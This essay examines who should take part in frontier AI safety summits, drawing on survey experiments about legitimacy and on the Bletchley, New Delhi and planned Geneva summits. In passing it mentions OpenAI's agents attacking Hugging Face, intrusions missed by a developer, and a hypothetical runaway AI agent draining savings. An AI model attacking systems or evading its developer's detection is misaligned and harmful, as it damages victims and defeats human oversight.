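Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it acknowledged that the discussions had been useful. But it had joined hoping to change how companies behave, and it found no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. The two increasingly disagreed on policy as well, since Access Now wanted to ban facial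 recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance.

The partnership has a partial defence. In 2019 it published a report warning against the use of existing risk-assessment algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial, so having companies on the board didn't prevent it from criticising AI. It also never had the power to give orders to its members, and it would soon have lost some of them if it had demanded a ban on their products. But the courts that used those algorithms weren't members, so the report doesn't show that the partnership could change what its own companies did. On that point, Access Now's complaint is convincing. Holding half the seats on a board brings little influence if the board can't decide anything that matters to the companies.

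### Whether to accept the invitation

A group that expects little influence has to decide whether to attend. If it goes, the host can claim its support and call the process open. If it stays away, it can't object in the room, and the host may replace it with a more agreeable group.

In its essay before the New Delhi summit, AI Now Institute gave practical as well as moral reasons for doubting whether to engage. It argued that campaigns against AI companies had been most effective at national and local level, for example over data centres, so a summit could distract people from more useful work. It found the organisers opaque and said the channels for participation often looked like a formality. It also noted that the second day of each summit had been set aside for closed conversations between governments and industry.

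The same essay gives reasons for engaging. The British summit's emphasis on catastrophic risks had provoked a wide debate about present harms, and France's theme of AI in the public interest had allowed groups to raise concerns about the market power of the large companies. The institute chose a middle course and worked with two other organisations to publish a series of conversations with critics around the summit. It doubted that this had much influence, writing that what people remembered from Paris was President Macron boasting about French AI companies.

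Other critics took part more directly. Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies co-chaired a research symposium on public participation in AI, timed for the summit. In *AI summit democratisation must mean power, not just access*, they argued that India could use the event to make participation a principle of AI governance. Davies works for Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter against the Bletchley guest list. Alanoca and Okolo observe that such side events have become the main meeting places for people the official agenda leaves out. These events help them organise, but may also make it easier for a host to exclude them from the official talks.

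How serious the two risks are depends on the group. Attending lends the talks little approval if the guest says publicly what was wrong with them, as the signatories of the 2023 communique did while still at Bletchley. It lends more if she has to keep the discussion confidential, because the host can cite her attendance while she can't make her objections public. Staying away does little harm when others will make the same point, but a great deal when the group has evidence that nobody in the room has.

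Leaving a forum is most effective when the organisers need the member who leaves. Access Now was one of around a hundred members of the Partnership on AI, which continued after it left. It would be harder to hold a frontier safety summit without a large developer. Civil society groups could gain some of the same leverage by acting together, but the groups that went to New Delhi and those that doubted the point of going had not agreed to do so.

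## Does wider participation make the public accept the outcome?

A host may benefit from inviting outsiders who don't change the agreement, if their presence makes the public more willing to trust it. According to Gampfer's *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (2013), activists and political scientists both see this as a main benefit of having civil society at the UN climate talks.

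### A right to attend and a reason to trust

*Legitimacy* can mean two things. A meeting has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make a decision, and sociological legitimacy if people believe it has that right. A survey can measure that belief but can't show whether it is justified.

A meeting may deserve more or less trust than the public gives it. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, data labellers have a right to be heard on rules about their pay, even if the public never learns that they took part. A host could also invite a popular charity, ignore everything it said and win trust that the meeting didn't deserve. So an experiment showing that participation has no effect on trust would not count against the claim that people have a right to take part.

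Nor does public trust give charities a democratic mandate, which many of them lack, as *Civil society in global environmental governance* points out.

### Three experiments on climate delegations

Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, tested whether involving civil society makes the public see such governance as more legitimate. They recruited a large international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the participants weren't a random sample of the public.

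In one experiment, participants filled five posts in their country's delegation to the next climate conference from a list of government agencies and civil society organisations. Most picked two or three of each. Some had first read that the talks should be transparent and representative, others that they should be effective, and others neither, but this made no difference to their choices. Gampfer concludes that people want civil society in the delegation, though not necessarily for those reasons. Participants may also have split the posts almost evenly because that seemed fair when given a mixed list.

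In another experiment, one group of participants saw a fictitious delegation made up only of government officials, while a second group saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Participants rated how transparent and representative the talks would be, and whether the delegation had the skills to reach a good agreement. The two groups gave almost the same ratings.

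Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives and rated the other outsiders about the same as officials. If people feel this way about AI companies too, a host probably won't gain much trust by adding one campaigner for every developer.

The remaining experiment produced much larger effects. Participants rated a delegation, and the researchers then told them that its membership would change from the following year. Gampfer reports that ratings fell dramatically when civil society was going to lose its places and rose substantially when it was going to gain some.

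A likely explanation is that people who see a single delegation have nothing to compare it with. But the study's design may also exaggerate the effect, because someone who answers the same questions twice, with only one new fact in between, can guess that the fact is supposed to matter.

Civil society was already well established at the climate talks, where 1,490 organisations had observer status in 2011 and 70% of national delegations included people from such groups. Frontier AI safety talks have no comparable settled practice. If the climate result carries over to them, a host risks losing more trust by excluding groups that the previous host admitted than by holding a new meeting without them.

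### Confidence in the UN and the IMF

In late 2016, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed about 5,700 people for *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), using samples designed to represent whole populations: 1,586 people in Germany, 1,393 in the United States, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines. Respondents read a short favourable description of the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public", then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a description.

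Each of the six qualities that the researchers described raised average confidence:

| What the description was about | Procedure or result | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on democracy within countries | Result | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Meetings held in public | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Result | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Result | 0.368 |
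| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

The three descriptions of procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points on average and the three descriptions of results by 0.43, so neither kind clearly matters more. The effects are modest: the 0.425-point rise for public meetings is the same as if about 42 people in 100 had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved.

The experiment tested the effect of holding meetings in public, not of who took part, so it offers little evidence about whom to invite. A televised meeting attended only by ministers would count as public. The sentence about an equal say comes a little closer to participation, and it had the smallest effect. The result supports publishing what happens at a summit more than it supports inviting more people. But publicity has a drawback too, since American central bankers asked fewer questions once they knew that their words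 would be made public.

The effects also varied by subject. For the IMF, every description except the one about an equal say made a statistically significant difference. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the descriptions of public meetings and of effects on democracy made a significant difference. None did for its work on climate change. Splitting the answers by subject left fewer people in each comparison, so the researchers may have missed some real effects.

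Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people react more to information about organisations they know little about, and that they demand more of organisations with the power to bind others. The first explanation implies that the effect should be larger for the frontier AI summits, because most people know little about them, while the second implies that it should be smaller, because the summits can't bind anyone.

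### Whether good procedure makes up for poor results

Bernauer and two other colleagues returned to the subject in 2020 with three survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom (3,000 people each). They asked about European cooperation on cross-border air pollution. Respondents cared about both how governments reached an agreement and what it would achieve. The promise of a good result hardly changed their opinion of the process, but they were less tolerant of a poor result when the process was also poor.

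We can't be sure from this study whether people give more weight to results or procedures. It described results in exact terms, such as percentage cuts in pollution, but procedures only in general terms, so respondents may have found the results easier to judge.

An experiment on other kinds of decisions also suggests that citizens care about democratic procedure independently of the outcome. The experiment, described in Democratic Audit's *Why it’s not just about the outcome* (2018), varied whether a commission consisted of elected representatives, local government delegates or independent experts, whether it worked in public, and how far it overspent its budget.

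This could matter a great deal for frontier safety, because success is hard to see. Unlike cleaner air, which people can eventually notice, a cyber attack prevented by a safety test goes unseen, so the public may have little except the process to judge by for long periods.

After a serious accident, however, a good process probably won't save an agreement's reputation. American researchers found that on morally important issues, the outcome affected even whether people thought the procedure had been fair. Voters who had lost their savings to a runaway AI agent would probably not forgive the government just because a consumer group had attended the talks.

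### What is known about AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people trust an AI agreement more when civil society or independent experts help make it. In the closest experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 across Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

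Each respondent compared nine pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

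Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose a safety proposal about 56% of the time and an innovation proposal about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred governments to firms as rule-makers by only about three points. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

So the content of a rule mattered about four times as much as who wrote it. This is evidence against the idea that a better choice of participants can win public support for a weak agreement. But the experiment offered only a choice between governments and firms, which leaves out most of what hosts of frontier safety talks have to decide. Respondents might have objected more strongly to firms that wrote rules in private, or less strongly to firms that only advised ministers.

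Half of the 3,513 UK residents surveyed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) said that current decisions about AI didn't represent their views and values, while 27% said that they did. People aged 65 to 74 were more likely to feel unrepresented (57%) than those aged 18 to 24 (40%). The institute carried out the survey with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024.

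The Ada Lovelace Institute campaigns for regulation and wants more groups in the talks, so it stands to benefit from this finding. However, the respondents came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research recruited at random, and 62% of the people it invited took part.

The survey doesn't show what would make the other half feel represented. When the institutes asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier, and 65% chose a way to appeal against decisions made by AI. And 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a harmful product. Including a trade unionist in a summit doesn't directly provide any of these, though she might argue for them there.

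### Why the effect may not reach the public

Wider participation can't change the opinion of people who don't know who took part. Dellmuth and colleagues designed their experiment on the assumption that people know the UN exists but have little idea how it makes decisions, and earlier surveys support this. People often don't know about AI that could affect them directly. Only 18% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims. Surely far fewer could say who attended the second-day session at Bletchley.

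If civil society's presence raised confidence by 0.4 points among people who knew about it, but only 5% of the public knew, average confidence would rise by 0.02 points. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that their experiment probably understates real-life effects, because people normally meet the same information many times. This is plausible for a UN body in the news every week, but less so for an AI summit, which gets a few days of coverage a year.

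People could also learn about the talks from a guest they already trust. The TUC, for example, could tell its unions' members that it had attended a summit and thought the agreement was sound. This builds acceptance only if the guest approves of the result. The campaigners who signed the communique at Bletchley attended the summit but criticised it, so anyone who relied on their judgment would have trusted it less. Hosts take this risk when they invite independent-minded guests.

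Wider participation could also lower trust if the guests seem to be there for show. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens on AI, and argues that policymakers weren't really listening. People who discover that nobody used their comments have a reason for distrust that people who were never asked don't have. Although the New Delhi summit was open to the public, critics remembered the one day when civil society was missing.

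There is little evidence that people punish this sort of participation. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied people who took part in AI-assisted group decisions through interviews, voting or both. Some wanted to know how others had voted, or to read "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass" when the group rejected a proposal. Participants' willingness to abide by a decision depended more on whether it seemed justified and transparent than on whether they agreed with it. One participant, however, judged legitimacy by the result, saying "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

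Unlike the public, these people had taken part in the decisions. The public can't tell whether a host listened to the participants unless the host or the participants say so afterwards.

### Whether acceptance is the right goal

Wider participation can make a bad agreement popular. If ministers and charities jointly announce a set of vague promises, voters may conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem and stop asking for a law. People would then be less safe because wider participation had made them more trusting. The danger is greater with frontier AI because few voters can judge the content of an agreement, such as whether the promised tests are thorough enough.

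Public opinion on who should control AI isn't always consistent. *Lost in Translation* cites a poll in which people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, although only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. A host trying to satisfy these respondents would get no clear guidance from the poll.

Defenders of participation can reply that governments easily abandon agreements that their voters don't support. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, describe growing challenges to international institutions from domestic opposition and nationalist parties, though these challenges vary greatly between countries and over time. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to last and be followed. They base this on earlier research, since their own experiment measured preferences only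 once and couldn't show which rules last.

As the reply says, a safety agreement has to outlast the government that signed it. But this is a stronger argument for popular rules than for including more participants. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents wanted safety, which a small group of ministers could provide. Public support also doesn't guarantee that governments will act. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. Competitors influenced Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause more than voters did.

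Hosts should want people to trust strong agreements and distrust weak ones, and a survey experiment could test whether including civil society and independent experts helps with that. Researchers would describe either a strict agreement or a vague one, and tell participants either that only governments and companies had attended or that these outsiders had been there too. In some versions the outsiders would endorse the agreement, and in others they would criticise it. If their presence alone raised trust in the vague agreement as much as in the strict one, hosts could invite them just to make a weak agreement look credible. If people instead followed the outsiders' judgement of the agreement, the outsiders' freedom to criticise it in public would matter more than the number of seats they had.

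## Ways to keep the main session small and the process open

A host can keep the main session small and let many more people contribute before, alongside or after it. Britain tried several such arrangements in 2023, international bodies have used some for decades, and Switzerland plans a few for Geneva. These arrangements address different complaints. For example, a workshop in advance gives people a hearing but no control over the guest list, while a travel grant helps only people who are already invited.

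### The workshops before Bletchley

The UK government counted 24 events in the run-up to the Bletchley summit. Its partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. Hundreds of people came, and ministers attended most of the events. Venture capital firms and think-tanks had their own roundtables.

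These workshops were a response to the complaint that the summit was closed, but the government had set the summit's five objectives before it asked for views. Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda, but they also raised bias, job losses and disinformation, and some feared that complex rules would favour the largest companies. On 31 October, the day before the summit, the government published a summary that didn't attribute any of the views or list the suggestions ministers had turned down.

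The government claimed that the views had "helped shape the conversation". Their most likely real effect was on the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio later chaired. Participants had wanted somebody to gather the world's evidence on AI risks, and the governments at Bletchley then asked for such a report. But Rishi Sunak had already proposed it in a speech on 26 October, after most of the workshops and before the summary came out. The workshops may have given officials the idea, or officials may have picked out the comments that suited an existing plan. A draft of the proposal dated before the first workshop would show that the plan came first.

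### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The AI Fringe was a series of public events held in London and elsewhere in Britain from 30 October to 3 November 2023, separate from the official summit. Its partners included Google DeepMind, Barclays, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Speakers could discuss any kind of AI, which addressed the complaint that the summit's subject was too narrow.

Afterwards the organisers published the views of academia, civil society and industry in separate chapters without trying to merge them, which kept the disagreements visible. The civil society chapter called for a new law letting regulators demand information from companies, while the industry chapter expressed hope that better-informed users would let the government rely less on uniform rules. The organisers were encouraged to see some of the Fringe's concerns in the government's later plans for regulating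 AI. This is weak evidence of influence, since the government had also held a public consultation on those plans.

The People's Panel on AI took part in the Fringe. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter against the summit's guest list, brought together 11 members of the public from across the country. Over four days they attended sessions at the British Library, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and discussed what they had learned with professional facilitators. They made seven recommendations:

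- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, experts and governments
- a British system of governance with citizens at its centre
- public education about AI
- retraining for workers, perhaps with money from employers
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being
- a shared vision of AI that serves human needs
- openness from everyone involved, for instance through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models

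For frontier safety, the flight recorder is the most useful of these recommendations. It would keep a protected record of what a model did, which investigators could open after an accident. The recommendation to keep the panel going is less surprising, because the panel's organisers campaign for public participation.

The AI Fringe calls the panel "representative", but 11 people are too few to match a country's population. If organisers drew 11 names at random, a group making up 5% of the population would have a 57% chance of having nobody on the panel. Citizens' assemblies usually deal with this by holding a two-stage lottery. The organisers might write to 10,000 random addresses, get 300 volunteers, and then draw 40 of them so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. Even so, the volunteers probably differ from the 97% who don't reply.

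The panel also came too late to affect the summit, because it finished on the Friday, the day after the leaders had gone home. It does seem to have changed its members, as one facilitator reported that several left with fewer fears about AI and more confidence that they could challenge a system that worked against them. A host that wanted such a panel to influence the talks would have to convene it months earlier, before settling the agenda.

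### Letting groups fill their own seats

In all these cases the organisers still chose whom to hear. Since the Earth Summit of 1992, the United Nations has instead recognised nine *Major Groups* in its talks on sustainable development, each of which organises itself and picks its own speakers. They are women; children and youth; indigenous peoples; non-governmental organisations; local authorities; workers and trade unions; business and industry; scientists; and farmers. Under a 2013 General Assembly resolution, the groups can attend all official meetings of the UN's main forum on the subject, see its documents, speak and submit recommendations, but they can't vote.

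Letting each group choose its own speaker answers the complaint that a host invites only the critics it can tolerate, but it doesn't prevent disputes about who belongs in which group. In the UN's scheme, trade unions have their own seat, but PauseAI would have to share one with every other non-governmental organisation, and OpenAI would sit with companies that only buy AI. Large organisations with permanent staff in New York or Geneva also find it easier to win the contest to speak for their group. And if groups gain influence mainly by bringing officials information, as Tallberg and colleagues found, choosing their own speaker helps them only if that person has information to offer.

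The International Labour Organization (ILO) goes further by giving outside groups a vote. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to its annual conference, and all four vote independently. Governments must choose the last two in agreement with the most representative employers' and workers' organisations. A new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Governments hold half the seats, so if everyone votes, they can't pass a treaty without some support from employers or workers. This arrangement works because employers and workers are easy to identify and most countries have federations of both, but nobody has a comparable list of the people whom frontier AI puts at risk.

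### Published criteria and declarations of interest

A host that prefers to choose its own guests can publish the standard it will use, so that a start-up that doesn't meet it knows why. A developer might qualify by having trained a model that scores within a set margin of the best on a named test, and an expert by having published a test of a frontier model in the past two years. The UN's open call for its scientific panel shows that people will apply when applications are open.

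*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) reports that in April 2026 participants in a Swiss consultation asked for openness about who gets invited to Geneva and how. Some of them made this request at a roundtable that was itself by invitation only. Its 42 participants came mostly from Swiss universities, technology companies and associations. The participant list includes people from Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but no one from a trade union or a consumer body.

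Declarations of interest let others judge whether a guest is independent. Each guest would state who employs and funds her, what shares she holds and which jobs she has accepted. But declaring an interest doesn't remove it, and can make advice more biased. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if they guessed too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A host should use the declarations when drawing up the guest list, not just print them in the programme.

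### Paying for the journey

People from poorer countries may be invited but unable to attend. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports on an online workshop held with the Swiss Federal Office of Communications on 6 May. More than 65 people from five regions attended, and their most consistent request was for travel money and help with visas. Some respondents to the April consultation also wanted fast-track visas and compensation for participants from lower-income countries.

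Grants of 4,000 Swiss francs each for 50 people would total 200,000 francs, or about 3% of the six million that Switzerland expects the main event to cost. The Swiss officials told the workshop that hearing from people and companies in the Global South was a priority, but *Collective Stewardship* records no promise of money. Swissnex, the Swiss network for science and innovation abroad, offers 2,000 francs each to most participants in one summit-related programme. They later contribute to a side event in Geneva, but the money is for a study week in San Francisco and wouldn't help someone like a Kenyan union official get to the summit.

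A grant can also compromise the recipient's independence. If the host chooses each year whom to fund, a campaigner who wants to come back has a reason to soften their criticism. An independent fund with a fixed budget would reduce this pressure.

### Minutes without names and answers in writing

A host can publish what people said without publishing who said it. Britain did this with the Bletchley roundtables. The Swiss consultation followed the same principle, known as the Chatham House Rule, but also published the participants' names, so readers can at least judge who was missing.

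The best evidence for publishing minutes without names comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members asked more questions when they expected the public to see only unattributed minutes. But nobody can hold a company to something that "one participant" said. Minutes could identify the type of speaker instead, as in "two developers opposed a deadline of 24 hours". That would protect a speaker who is one of ten developers in the room, but it would reveal who spoke if the group had only one trade unionist.

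To address the complaint that consultations are for show, the host should also have a duty to reply to comments. American government agencies must respond to the significant comments they receive when they make regulations, and courts have struck down rules because an agency ignored one. The UN climate panel also answers each comment from expert reviewers and publishes the comments and answers together.

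A summit host could set a deadline for submissions and, at least two months before the meeting, publish a table of the proposals it had accepted or rejected, with a reason for each. The April consultation in Switzerland drew 55 written submissions, few enough to answer one by one. If thousands arrived, the host would have to group them by subject. Participants in the May workshop asked for similar openness about how their contributions feed into decisions.

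A summit host's duty would be weaker than an American agency's, because no court can force the host to reconsider. The duty would still make influence easier to trace. If Britain had published such a table in October 2023, readers would know whether the idea of a scientific report came from the workshops.

### The plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the research centre CERN until 2025, to coordinate the preparations. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) estimates the cost at about six million francs.

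Switzerland also wants private money for its 2027 AI summit, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. The Swiss Federal Council has promised that sponsors won't influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes, but the promise doesn't cover the guest list. The government could address this by publishing each sponsor's name and contribution alongside the guest list.

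Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told a technology forum in September that he mainly wanted ministers responsible for AI to attend, not heads of state and government. cash.ch reports that he had earlier said this would allow "concrete" discussions, and that representatives of past host countries will also be invited. Blick gives cost as the reason, since a leaders' meeting would be more expensive. Both reasons are sensible, and inviting ministers instead of leaders also makes it harder to cite security as a reason for keeping people out, as the New Delhi organisers did.

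At a UN meeting in July, Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired in 2026, and wanted the UN to "lead by example" in its own practices, as Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève aura lieu* also reports. Campaigners can fairly ask Switzerland to meet the same standard in Geneva, but Rösti did not promise that it would.

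By late November 2026 the plans for the Geneva summit were still vague about outsiders. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists governments, international organisations, academia, the private sector and civil society as participants, but gives no numbers, guest list or selection criteria. The Road to Geneva event series will include consultations open to businesses, researchers and civil society. These are meant to start discussions before the summit, but the office doesn't explain how the results will reach the ministers.

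Several larger events will surround the ministers' meeting. The UN's AI for Good summit, which includes an exhibition of practical uses of AI, will run back to back with it, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. PAIRS, a research symposium on public participation in AI, will run alongside it, and digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes the Swiss digital economy, plans a large side event. Geneva may therefore end up with a small meeting within a very large event, as New Delhi did.

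Swiss parliamentarians are more concerned about what the summit covers than about who attends. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that on 2 October members of all six groups in the National Council, the larger chamber, demanded that the government put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* adds that they asked for more resources and an explicit target. Rösti had said in September that he was aiming for a joint declaration, which the next host, the United Arab Emirates, would develop further in 2028. He also wants as little regulation as possible and expects companies to set many of the standards themselves, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*.

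Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council and one of those behind the demand, wrote on 25 November that the government now recommends accepting it (Andrey 2026, in *Parldigi direkt*). Such a motion binds the Swiss government only if both chambers of parliament pass it.

The parliamentarians' priorities differ sharply from those of the April consultation. Both groups disliked mere declarations, but GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace drew five priority areas from the consultation responses: trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy, human rights, and help for smaller states. None of them was extreme risk. The organisers acknowledge that the respondents weren't a statistical sample. The consultation also took place three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the difference may reflect events as much as who took part. A host that consults only once,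 more than a year ahead, may be planning for concerns that have since changed.

### A hundred seats for three purposes

Suppose a host has 100 seats for officials and outsiders together. It has to fill them for three separate meetings: one to exchange secret data about past incidents, one to agree a standard for testing models, and one to decide how much risk the public should bear. One possible division is:

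| Participants | Secret incident data | Testing standard | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government officials or elected politicians | 60 | 32 | 50 |
| Developers | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Independent experts | 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Civil society | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Members of the public, drawn by lot | 0 | 0 | 20 |

**Secret incident data.** To limit how many people hear each secret, the host splits 100 participants into 20 rooms of five and assigns one incident to each room. Every room has an official from the country that suffered the damage, an official from the developer's home country, a government specialist who writes the record, an engineer from the developer, and an independent investigator. If each person has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking, any given secret has about a 5% chance of getting out, compared with 63% in a single room of 100. The chance that at least one secret leaks is still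 63%, but each leaker can reveal only one incident. The specialists then compare their records to check whether the same flaw caused several incidents, and publish a summary without the dangerous details.

An intelligence official would want to replace the 20 investigators with government staff. In reply, the host could point to the intrusions that Transluce found and OpenAI missed. A rights group would instead object that these rooms could still hide an embarrassing failure, and would ask for an observer with security clearance to check the published summary against the records.

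**Testing standard.** The participants are writing rules, so they have time to argue and little need for secrecy. The officials come from regulators and public testing institutes, and the experts have tested frontier models themselves. Civil society's 18 seats go to groups worried about severe risks as well as to unions, patients' organisations and consumer bodies, because these groups would ask for different tests. The developers can point out tests that wouldn't work.

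The host requires 67 votes to adopt the standard. The two largest groups have 64 votes between them, so votes must come from at least three groups. No group can block the standard alone, since that would take 34 votes. This is a version of the ILO's method with a stricter condition on who has to agree.

A developer might ask for 34 seats, enough for a veto, arguing that a standard is useless if the companies can't carry it out. A supporter of the tobacco model would let developers give evidence but not vote. If the developers' 18 votes went to the officials, the officials would have 50 and could adopt a standard with only the experts' support.

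Only the 50 politicians vote on risk to the public, because the decision depends on values and voters can remove the politicians or the governments they serve. The eight experts explain the estimates and where they disagree with each other. The four developers answer questions and leave. Civil society groups elect their own 18 representatives, and the 20 members of the public have already spent several months studying the subject. Before voting, the politicians must answer the recommendations of these 38 people in writing.

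A defender of small meetings could argue for halving the meeting by having non-voters submit their views in writing instead of attending. The host could reply that politicians find it harder to ignore a question from someone in the room. Others could object that the meeting is too small, since 50 politicians from 50 countries leave out 143 UN members, whose people also bear the risk. Giving civil society's 18 seats to more governments would still leave 125 countries absent.

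A worldwide lottery for the 20 public seats would spread them more evenly. On average, India would get between three and four seats per summit, and Britain would get one about every six summits. British voters might not accept a level of risk that no Briton had helped to discuss, although most of the world's people are already in that position at every summit.
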